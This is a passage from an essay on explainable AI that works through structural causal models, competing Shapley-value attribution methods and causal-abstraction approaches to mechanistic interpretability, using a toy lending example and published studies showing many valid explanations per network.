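Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, give a precise form of this equivalence. Two acyclic SCMs with the same endogenous variables are exogenously isomorphic if we can order those variables in a way that suits both models and find a function h_i for each exogenous variable such that:

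1. h_i is one-to-one, so that each old value corresponds to exactly one new value and none is left over.
2. The functions carry the old probability distribution over to the new one.
3. The equations match, f′_i(v, h_i(u_i)) = f_i(v, u_i), for every setting v of the endogenous variables and almost every u_i.

In our example, h leaves U_E unchanged and maps U_I to U′ = 1 − U_I. Since U_I = 1 has probability 0.2, so does U′ = 0. The equations match because E equals 1 − U_I exactly when E XOR U_I is 1.

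Chen and Du prove that isomorphic models agree on every observational, interventional and counterfactual statement. Their proof takes the variables in causal order. When the exogenous values match, the first variable has the same value in both models, and so does each later one, because its parents agree and its equations match. This still holds after an intervention, which sets a variable to the same constant in both models. Since matching exogenous values also have matching probabilities, every calculated probability is the same.

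Each exogenous variable must be recoded by its own function, which can't depend on any other variable. Suppose we replace U_I with W = U_E XOR U_I and write the income equation as I = W. Every context still produces the same degree and income, so the data don't change. But education no longer affects income in the new model, so a degree wouldn't help the refused non-graduate. This recoding fails because it turns U_I into W differently for graduates and non-graduates, which moves the effect of education into an exogenous variable.

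Two causal models can agree on the data and on experiments but disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (Tan, Chen and Du, 2026) compares two models in which X and the other exogenous factor, U, are independent and standard normal. In the first, Y equals U when X is positive and −U when X is negative. In the second, Y always equals U. Both models produce the same data and the same results for any experiment on X. But if X = 1 and Y = 2 in some case, changing X to −1 would make Y equal −2 in the first model and leave it at 2 in the second. The paper's intended application is robotics, where U might be a hidden shove during one attempt to open a door.

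### How many factors there are

Exogenous isomorphism is enough for two models to give the same answers, but it isn't necessary. Suppose U_I has three values instead of two: 0 for most people (probability 0.8), 1 for those with a family business (0.15) and 2 for young footballers who would lose a professional contract by going to university (0.05). Values 1 and 2 both make income the opposite of education. We can't match three values one-to-one with two, so this model isn't isomorphic to the original, but it gives the same answer to every query about degrees, incomes and decisions. Most people would call a family business and a football contract two different underlying factors, but the two-value model merges them without changing the answer to any of those queries.

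We can also change the number of exogenous variables. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes a forest fire with a single exogenous variable whose value is a pair (i, j), where i determines whether lightning strikes and j whether an arsonist drops a match, but we could equally use two variables. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that two SCMs can agree on all counterfactuals even though their graphs differ when we include the exogenous variables. So the system's behavior alone may not determine how many underlying factors there are.

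The way people's incomes respond to education stays fixed. There are four possible functions from E to I: income is always low, always high, the same as E or the opposite of E. In the lending example, the last two have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the first two have probability zero. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) calls an SCM canonical if the only role of each exogenous variable is to select one of these functions. Any SCM whose endogenous variables are discrete has a canonical version that gives the same counterfactual answers. De Lara traces the idea to a 1994 paper by Balke and Pearl and uses such representations to characterise which SCMs are counterfactually equivalent when there are no hidden common causes.

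For Q2, the SCM determines that a degree raises income for 80 per cent of applicants and lowers it for 20 per cent, but not whether the 20 per cent are heirs, footballers or both.

This creates a problem for Karimi's phrase "the unique true SCM". According to his companion theorem, a model with even one wrong equation or a wrong P(U) must answer at least one of the six questions incorrectly. The version with U′ differs from the original in both its equations and P(U), yet it answers every query correctly. Karimi assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two SCMs under consideration. That can hold only if we exclude relabelled copies from the start or count a label as part of the answer to Q2. In the second case, a model could be "wrong" merely because its author wrote 1 where someone else wrote 0.

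It would be better to say that the truth is a class of equivalent SCMs. The sufficiency theorem still holds, because any member of the class gives all the answers. Karimi also grants, near the end of his paper, that no way of dividing a system into variables is universally correct. This is a larger concession, because it applies to the endogenous variables as well, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of one true SCM.

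### Factors the model cannot explain

Even if we agree on the exogenous variables, an SCM can't explain them. For example, it specifies that U_I = 1 with probability 0.2, but not why this holds for a fifth of applicants.

Halpern and Pearl illustrate this with a television that has sound but no picture. Let T = 1 if the picture tube works and S = 1 if there is a picture. The exogenous variable U_0 determines whether the tube works, so T = U_0. A second exogenous variable, U_1, stands for any other fault. If U_1 = 0, then S = T. If U_1 = 1, then S = 0 whether or not the tube works.

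Suppose the tube is fine and U_1 = 1. Halpern and Pearl don't allow exogenous variables in explanations, so nothing in the model can explain the missing picture. Now add an endogenous variable N with the equation N = U_1, and let S depend on N instead of U_1. The probabilities of a working tube and of a picture stay the same, but N = 1 now counts as an explanation, even though N only names the unknown fault. Halpern and Pearl think this is common, as when people introduced gods to explain otherwise inexplicable events, or when doctors name clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations.

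A new variable sometimes stands for something we can check independently. In another of their examples, Victoria has a tan after a holiday in the Canary Islands. If the weather there and her visits to tanning salons are exogenous, her tan has no complete explanation, because it might have been cloudy and she might have tanned some other way. If we make both endogenous, "she went to the Canaries and it was sunny" is a complete explanation. Formally, we have done the same thing as with N. But we can look up the weather, whereas the only known way to check N is to see whether a television with a good tube has a picture. The SCM doesn't record this difference in what we know about the variables.

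### What a larger model adds

We can model what produces U_I instead of only naming it. Suppose a degree harms only people whose parents own a firm (B = 1) in a place where trade is good (D = 1). Let B and D be independent, with P(B = 1) = 0.25 and P(D = 1) = 0.8. Let F = 1 when B and D are both 1, and replace the income equation with I = E XOR F. Since P(F = 1) = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, the larger model gives the same answers as before to every query about degrees, incomes and decisions.

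We can also use the larger model to answer questions that we couldn't ask in the smaller one, which has no variable for trade. If trade were bad everywhere, do(D = 0), a degree would harm nobody, and every approved applicant would be a graduate. If trade were good everywhere, do(D = 1), a degree would harm a quarter of applicants, and 75 per cent of those approved would be graduates.

The larger model takes as given that a quarter of parents own firms, just as the smaller one took U_I as given. Adding more equations will always leave something unexplained, because in any finite acyclic model the first variable in the causal order has no endogenous parents, so its value is either a constant or comes from exogenous variables alone.

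Somebody therefore has to choose where to stop. Halpern says the exogenous variables encode, to some extent, the background that the modeller wants to take for granted. In a model of an ordinary forest fire, we would usually take oxygen for granted, so it can't count as a cause. For a fire on Mount Everest, we might give oxygen its own variable, and then it could count as one. In the first part of their work on causes, Halpern and Pearl write that much depends on which variables are exogenous and that they have no general theory of how to choose them.

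Modeling everything wouldn't avoid the choice of what to include. Pearl argues in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* that causality disappears from a model of the whole universe because nobody is left outside it to intervene.

How far back to trace the causes depends on what the model is for. A lender that wants to know why most of its borrowers are graduates can take U_I as given. A government deciding whether to subsidise degrees would want to know why a degree harms one applicant in five.

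## How inputs affect the output

Q3 is about how the predictor turns inputs into outputs. For the lending predictor, the complete answer is Y = I, but few predictors have such a short answer. There are more than a billion ways to fill in a form with 30 yes-or-no boxes, so a list of every decision would be too long to read. People therefore ask for a partial answer, such as the effect of one input or a score for each input, and these requests can be ambiguous even when the predictor is simple.

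### Changing the form or changing the person

To find the effect of a degree on approvals, we could change either what the form says about people's degrees or whether people have them. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates these two changes by using one variable for the true feature and another for the algorithm's input. In the lending example, let E* and I* be the entries on the form. We add the equations E* = E and I* = I to the joint SCM, and the predictor becomes Y = I*.

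Under do(E* = 1), a clerk ticks the degree box on every form. The income entries stay the same, so the approval rate stays at 0.5. Under do(E = 1), everyone actually gets a degree, which also affects incomes, and the approval rate rises to 0.8, as we found earlier.

It helps to compare this with the second lender from earlier, who approves graduates. Call the first lender's predictor f and the second's g.

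| Intervention | Approval rate under f (income) | Approval rate under g (degree) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| do(E* = 1), tick every degree box | 0.5 | 1 |
| do(E = 1), give everyone a degree | 0.8 | 1 |
| do(I* = 1), enter a high income on every form | 1 | 0.5 |
| do(I = 1), give everyone a high income | 1 | 0.5 |

Changing the form and changing the person have different effects only for the degree under f, because that is the only case where the variable affects another input the predictor uses.

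Both answers are useful. An auditor who suspects that the lender reads the degree box needs the result for do(E* = 1), as does an applicant considering lying about a degree. A government considering free degrees needs the result for do(E = 1). Karimi's wording suggests that he means changing the form, since Q3 is about inputs and Definition 4.1 mentions the effect of "manipulating inputs". So does one of the tools he lists under Q3, the partial dependence plot, which shows how the output changes with one or two features while the others stay fixed. But his theorem uses the SCM of the data-generating process, where changing someone's education also changes their income.

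### Sharing out the credit

The best-known way to score inputs comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members, and SHAP applies it to predictors by treating the inputs as the team. For an approved applicant with a degree and a high income, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the degree and the income.

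Let v(S) be the value that a set S of inputs achieves without the others. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φ_i = the sum, over all sets S that leave out i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φ_i is the average of what i adds, over every order in which the team could assemble. Our two inputs can join in only two orders:

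φ_E = ½ [v(E) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(E, I) − v(I)]

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Linearity: if we combine two games by a weighted sum, the shares combine in the same way.
- Nullity: a member who never adds anything gets zero.
- Symmetry: two members who always add the same amount get the same share.

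This uniqueness is much of the method's appeal. But as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out, the values are unique only once someone has specified v. A predictor needs a complete form, so we can't say what it outputs "when only the degree is known" until we decide how to fill in the income box. There are three main ways to do it:

- The marginal version draws the missing entries from all applicants, whatever the known entries are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
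- The conditional version draws them from applicants who share the known entries: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- The causal version sets the known features by intervention in the world SCM and lets the equations produce the rest: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Many researchers call the marginal version "interventional", because it corresponds to an intervention on the form. The causal version intervenes on the person.

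For our applicant and the predictor f, v(∅) = 0.5, v(I) = 1 and v(E, I) = 1 in all three versions, so only v(E) can differ. In the marginal version, v(E) is the share of all applicants with high incomes, 0.5, so the degree gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. In the conditional version, v(E) is P(I = 1 | E = 1), and in the causal version it is P(I = 1 | do(E = 1)). Both are 0.8, so the degree gets ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15 in each.

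For g, only v(I) can differ between the versions. It is 0.5 in the marginal version and P(E = 1 | I = 1) = 0.8 in the conditional one. In the causal version it is P(E = 1 | do(I = 1)) = 0.5, because raising someone's income doesn't change whether they have a degree.

| Version | Degree, under f | Income, under f | Degree, under g | Income, under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
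| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Causal | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |

In each case the predictor does not use one of the inputs. The marginal version always assigns that input zero, while the conditional version assigns it a nonzero value in all of these cases. The causal version assigns it a nonzero value only if it affects the input that the predictor uses.

The conditional and causal versions agree about f only because nothing outside the model influences both education and income. In the family-business variant of the example, where an outside factor does influence both, v(∅) is 0.7, and v(E) is 0.7 in the marginal version, 1 in the conditional version and 0.8 in the causal version. The degree's attributions are then 0, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively.

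### Should an unused input get credit?

Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version. In their main example, two binary features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and the predictor outputs the first feature. When both features are 1, the conditional version gives the second feature 0.25, half of the total credit, although the predictor never uses it. This doesn't violate Shapley's nullity condition, because learning the second feature does change the conditional v. But they think we should care whether an input affects the predictor's output, rather than whether learning it changes v.

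Their positive argument depends on the distinction between features and inputs. The inputs cause the output, however the real features are causally related. If we intervene on some inputs and leave the others alone, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and the average output is exactly the marginal v. So to explain the algorithm, we can calculate the marginal v without knowing anything about causes in the world.

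They also support their view with experiments on linear predictors, where they take an input's correct share to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. They find that the marginal version comes closer to this share than the conditional one does. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear predictor. The experiments therefore measure how far the conditional version is from the marginal one, which isn't evidence that either is right.

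The main objection to the marginal version is that it tests the predictor on inputs that cannot occur. In an example from Frye and colleagues, which uses census data, it can combine "never married" with "husband". The output for such a record may be arbitrary, because no such record appeared in the predictor's training data. If the output comes from an SCM that rules the combination out, there may be no output. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) examines this case.

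In the family-business version of the lending example, every graduate has a high income. Suppose a third predictor, h, approves anyone who has a degree or a high income. Then h and f make the same decision about every applicant who could apply. They would differ only on a graduate with a low income, and no such applicant exists. For our approved graduate, the marginal version assigns the degree a value of 0 under f and 0.15 under h, while the conditional version assigns it 0.15 under both.

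Supporters of the conditional version can ask why the explanation of a real decision should depend on what the predictor would output for a form that will never arrive. Supporters of the marginal version can answer that f and h are different programs. An auditor would want to know that h reads the degree box, particularly since low-income graduates might start to apply next year. The two sides disagree about whether a predictor's behaviour on impossible inputs is part of what we want to explain, and knowing f, h and the whole population doesn't settle that.

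Asking which version people find easiest to follow doesn't help either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing entry separately, which produces even more impossible combinations than the usual marginal version.

### Credit for root causes

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object to the marginal version for a different reason, which is that it captures only direct effects and so ignores root causes that work through other features. They trained a predictor of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared 10 October with 3 December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the predicted rentals were about 6,100 and 6,200. The marginal version explains both days in nearly the same way, by the temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal version divides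 the credit between the season and the temperature, and explains the two days differently.

They also reject the conditional version, because it doesn't distinguish causes from effects. We can check this with the three models from the previous section, which fit the lender's files equally well. In the first, education affects income; in the second, income affects education; and in the third, family wealth affects both. Under f, the conditional version attributes 0.15 to our applicant's degree in all three models. The causal version attributes 0.15 to it in the first model and 0 in the other two, where giving someone a degree would not change their income. Calculating the causal version therefore requires information that is in the SCM but not in the files.

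Frye and colleagues instead keep the conditional v, drop the symmetry condition, and count only the orders in which causes join before their effects. In our example the degree must then join first, so under f it gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and income gets the remaining 0.2. They also test a predictor that estimates from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex has a fairly small ordinary Shapley value there but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

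Heskes and colleagues reply that these asymmetric values can change abruptly without good reason. For example, if a predictor outputs the XOR of two independent fair coins and the output is 1, each coin gets ¼. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second changes these values to 0 and ½ respectively, though the coins and the predictor are the same. They accept that asymmetric values may still be better when causes clearly come earlier in time, since people tend to blame the root cause.

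All of these versions average over other applicants, even when they explain the decision about one person. Consider a refused graduate, with E = 1 and I = 0. Under f, the conditional and causal versions both give the degree +0.15, which suggests that it helped. A degree does help most people, but as we saw earlier, this person would have got the loan without it. Counterfactual Shapley values, which keep the person's own context fixed, belong with the question of why a decision was made.

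### The model, the data or the disease

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that no version is best in general. They recommend the marginal version to people who want to be "true to the model" and the conditional version to people who want to be "true to the data", and test each in a suitable case.

Their first case is a model that predicts default, trained on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked by marginal rather than conditional Shapley values. In the second case, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values spread credit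 over the whole group, and ranking by them identified more of the 40 genes.

The loan result is less helpful to applicants than it looks. The marginal version describes changes to one entry on the form, such as setting a feature to its average, that leave the other entries alone. But when real applicants change one thing in their lives, other things change as a result, as with salary and savings in the earlier loan example. Under f, the marginal version attributes none of a non-graduate's refusal to the lack of a degree, although every refused non-graduate would have got the loan with a degree.

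The conditional version isn't a reliable guide to causes in the world either. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. If the reading is 130, the paper's numbers imply a probability of diabetes of about 99 per cent for a patient who ate 20 grams, but well under 1 per cent for one who ate 100 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the reading. The conditional version therefore counts a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that large breakfasts protect against the disease.

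They propose another version, which intervenes on the other features but only observes the one it is scoring. It gives breakfast a score of zero and credits the glucose reading with the information that breakfast provides. They object that the causal version of Heskes and colleagues still gives breakfast a negative score. But that version is about the predictor's output, and a good predictor does lower its estimate when the form reports a larger breakfast. Like the bowl in the flour example, breakfast is useful for predicting the outcome even though it is irrelevant to it. Zero is therefore the right score for someone asking what is related to diabetes, but not for someone asking how the predictor uses the form.

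### What the SCM leaves open

Researchers still don't agree on a default. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional version as standard. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The *shapr* (2025) package offers conditional, asymmetric and causal versions, and the causal version requires the user to supply an ordering of the features and specify where there is confounding. New versions keep appearing, such as the one in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026).

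Someone with the joint SCM can calculate every version of v, and therefore the Shapley values. The marginal v comes from an intervention on the form, the conditional v from an observational query, and the causal v from an intervention on the person. This is consistent with Karimi's theorem. But Janzing and Heskes could share the same SCM, agree on every number in our tables and still disagree about whether the degree should get 0 or 0.15. The missing ground truth that Karimi hopes to supply would not settle this dispute, because it isn't about how the system works.

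Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that the question of which attribution method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They suggest that researchers report their choices using a ten-item checklist. That is good practice, but the choice is not only a matter of preference. For example, a government that relied on the marginal version's zero would wrongly conclude that free degrees can't affect the first lender's approvals.

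*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) takes a better approach by first defining what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. Under f, the degree is irrelevant in the sense that the predictor ignores it, and also in the sense that it tells us nothing more about the decision once we know the income. But it is relevant in the sense that graduates get more approvals, and also in the sense that giving people degrees would change the decisions. All four statements are true, and they answer different questions.

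Karimi could therefore reply that we shouldn't blame the model when a question is ambiguous. "What happens if the clerk ticks the degree box?" is about the form, "What happens if people get degrees?" is about the world, and "What does a degree tell us about the decision?" is about the data. Each question corresponds to one query, which we can answer with the SCM. On this view, people who disagree about attribution are mostly asking different questions in the same words.

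I think the reply succeeds for those questions, but 0.15 is not the answer to any of them. If everyone got a degree, the approval rate would rise by 0.3. The causal version halves this because in one of the two joining orders the income is already known, so the degree adds nothing. The asymmetric version leaves out that order and keeps the full 0.3. We could choose between them if someone asked how to divide credit between a cause and its effect in a specified way, but people who ask how a degree affects their chances are seldom asking for that.

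## How the internal mechanisms work

Attribution scores relate a predictor's inputs to its output without describing the computation between them. Q4 is about that computation. In the lending example there is nothing more to find, because Y = I is a single step. A neural network takes many steps, and people want to know what those steps compute together.

### Knowing every equation

For Q4, we often don't have to imagine that someone gave us the true SCM, as we have until now. Some developers publish the weights of their networks, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit (or neuron) affects the units after it. Anyone who downloads them has an equation for every unit, and can set any unit to any value and run the network again. In Karimi's terms, that person has the true predictor SCM. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) says that in an obvious sense "we already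 know all the low-level causal facts" about such a model. Nobody can measure or change the small parts of a brain or an economy so exactly.

But these facts don't help people much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, has about 8 billion weights. Reading one per second would take about 250 years, and afterward the reader could say how the model computes each number from earlier ones, but not what the numbers are for. Geiger and colleagues call such low-level explanations known but opaque.

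This makes Q4 the most direct test of Karimi's claim. If the true SCM were enough to explain how a network works, people would understand every open-weight model as soon as it was released, and mechanistic interpretability would be unnecessary.

By Definition 4.1, the complete list of equations is an accurate and complete answer to Q4, but it is also a copy of the thing we wanted explained. Karimi doesn't rely on this answer. He concedes that tracking billions of low-level nodes "does not scale to human comprehension", and calls for models that group them into high-level variables that people can understand. He could still argue that the SCM is enough, since we would derive the simpler model from it. Whether he is right depends on whether the SCM also determines how to simplify it.

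### Grouping units into variables

One example is a network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is 0 or 1. It uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(b − a)

h3 = ReLU(c − d) and h4 = ReLU(d − c)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4) and k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

Z = 1 − k1 − k2

Even with so few equations, it takes a while to see what the network does. A short algorithm describes it better:

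P = 1 if a = b, and 0 otherwise

Q = 1 if c = d, and 0 otherwise

Z = 1 if P = Q, and 0 otherwise

So the network checks whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. It is a simplified version of a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand to compare pairs of shapes.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its variables and interventions correspond to the network's. We can check whether they do.

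1. Give each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, and set aside any units left over. Here P gets h1 and h2, Q gets h3 and h4, and we set aside k1 and k2. The inputs and the output correspond to themselves.
2. For each group, state which activations (values of the units) correspond to which value of the variable. P is 1 when h1 and h2 are both 0, and P is 0 when exactly one of them is 1. The rule for Q is the same.
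3. Intervene on the network, solve it and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. Then translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm and solve that. The results must be the same for every intervention that has a translation.

If L is the network, H the algorithm, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions, the condition in step 3 is:

τ(solution of L under i) = solution of H under ω(i)

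We still have to choose values for the units when we intervene. Most values never occur when the network runs normally, so they have no translation. An interchange intervention avoids this problem by taking the values from another run. We choose a base input and a source input, run the network on the source, copy the activations of one group of units, and put them into the run on the base.

| Run | a, b, c, d | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | Z |
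|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

In the algorithm, the same swap takes P = 0 from the source and keeps Q = 0 from the base, so Z = 1, as in the network. There are 256 pairs of base and source for P, another 256 for Q, and 4,096 ways to swap both from two sources. The network and the algorithm agree on all of these swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which they agree, is 100 per cent.

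This is a stricter test than comparing outputs. A different algorithm could check whether a = c and whether b = d, and output 1 if the two answers are the same. It gives the right output for all 16 inputs. But if we pair "a = c" with h1 and h2 and run the 256 swaps, its output matches the network's on only 128. No other group of units would work either, because the network doesn't preserve the information about whether a = c. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the same activations in every unit after the inputs, although a = c only in the first.

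So far this supports Karimi, since we used the network's equations to find a readable algorithm and reject a false one. But we can answer fewer questions with the algorithm than with the SCM. For example, if we set h1 and h2 both to 1 while c = d, the network outputs −1, and the algorithm has no corresponding state. Definition 4.1 requires complete answers, and according to Karimi's companion theorem, only the true SCM provides them all. Yet anyone who wants to understand the network would choose the algorithm.

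### Variables that no unit carries

The alignment was easy to find because each variable had its own units. Geiger and colleagues give an example where this fails. A network computes x1 AND x2, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but first it rotates the inputs by 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2

y2 = −0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The output is 1 if 1.28 y1 + 0.60 y2 = 2 (coefficients rounded), which is equivalent to x1 + x2 = 2. Both hidden units depend on both inputs, so neither stands for x1.

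Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0). Taking x1 from the source should give 1 AND 1, which is 1. But if we replace y1 with its source value, the weighted total is about 1.77, so the output is 0. To get the correct output, we have to rotate the activations back, replace the first coordinate with the source's, and rotate again. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention.

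The rotation loses no information, and both sets of coordinates describe the network correctly. As with the exogenous variables in the lending example, we can recode the SCM without changing what it implies. But here we recode the endogenous variables, and the choice of coordinates determines whether anyone can understand the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues also describe a network trained to compare pairs of shapes. Its weights don't show whether it follows the simple algorithm, but the researchers can train a rotation under which it does, using a method called distributed alignment search.

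We also have to decide how finely to divide a variable's values. We translated both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as P = 0, which is fine for someone who only wants to know whether a and b differ, but not for someone who wants to know which is larger. Geiger and colleagues mention the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

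### Many explanations of one network

If the SCM determined the right simplification, examining a whole network and trying every candidate should leave one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the function that produces incomes in the lending example. The network was small enough for them to list the candidates.

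They searched in two ways, which correspond to the main strategies in mechanistic interpretability. The first starts with circuits, parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit alone, with everything else removed, and called it perfect if it still computed XOR without error. Then they worked through each perfect circuit layer by layer, looking for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations.

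Researchers found 85 perfect circuits in a network that computes a very simple function. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, giving 45,543 explanations of the network in total.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for ways to map it onto the network. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR and tested the mappings with interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed with 100 per cent accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways, even counting only minimal mappings.

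It may seem odd that so many explanations can pass. One reason is that networks often do the same job more than once. Suppose a network has inputs A and B and four hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(A − B) and h2 = ReLU(B − A)

s = A + B and t = ReLU(A + B − 1)

It outputs 1 if ½(h1 + h2) + ½(s − 2t) is more than ¼. Both terms are ½ when A and B differ, and 0 otherwise. If we remove s and t, the remaining circuit checks for "A without B, or B without A". If we remove h1 and h2 instead, it checks for "at least one, but not both". Both circuits give the right output for every input, but they use different algorithms.

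Someone with the SCM can see that the network does both and adds the results, which is a better description than either. So some of the ambiguity comes from testing a circuit alone, which hides what the rest of the network contributes. But even within one circuit, a unit like s, with values 0, 1 and 2, can have more than one label. It is an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these labels, but often several still fit.

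When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping. The true totals are higher, because the researchers tested only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions.

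These networks are tiny, and nobody can list all the circuits in a large one. As a partial check, Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, examined only its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. This doesn't prove that large language models have the same problem, but anyone who thinks size removes it has to explain why.

The experiment is a problem for Karimi's claim that disagreement in XAI comes from the failure to seek the true causal model. Méloux and colleagues had the true model of each network and could run any intervention, but they still found tens of thousands of explanations that met the field's standards.

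### When any algorithm fits

The rotated network showed that we sometimes need to recode the units before we can find an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens if we allow any recoding that loses no information, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given these assumptions:

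1. One could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ends. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with at least one to spare in each layer.
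5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The abstraction has to hold for interchange interventions, in which all the values come from actual runs.

The proof uses the recoding as a lookup table. The second assumption implies that the activations in any layer determine which input the network received. The recoding can therefore compute the value of the algorithm's variable for that input and store it in one coordinate, with everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no input produces. The recoding can map this combination to any unused activations, so it is defined to use ones that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

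The network that compares pairs shows how little this has to do with a network's mechanism. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because the inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 produce the same activations, which is why we could reject the rival algorithm. Suppose we add units that copy a, b, c and d from layer to layer. The recoding can then use the copies to determine whether a = c, and after a swap it can set h1 to h4 to whatever values produce the rival's output. The rival now passes every test, even though the new units have no effect on the network's output.

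Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such recodings can be learned in practice. They compared using no recoding, linear recodings (such as rotations) and non-linear recodings, for which they trained a second, reversible network. In one experiment, networks compared two pairs of vectors, much as ours compares pairs of bits. With linear recodings, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the early layers well and the third layer badly, which would suggest that the information is easier to find early on. With non-linear recodings, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the difference between layers disappeared. It reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

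The other main experiment used language models from the Pythia family. In a typical case, the model is given a text in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango and Kristi hands it to someone. The text stops before the name, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With non-linear recodings, this algorithm fitted models with random weights perfectly. It also fitted the smaller trained models, which never learned to do the task.

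These results go beyond the theorem, since a random network doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption. If an algorithm for a task fits a network that can't do the task, the fit must come from the recoding. But one algorithm, which copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step, stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of recoding. Sutter and colleagues think their second network was too small for it. Accuracy was also low when they trained a recoding on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set. The theorem guarantees that a recoding exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new cases.

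### Ways to narrow the choice

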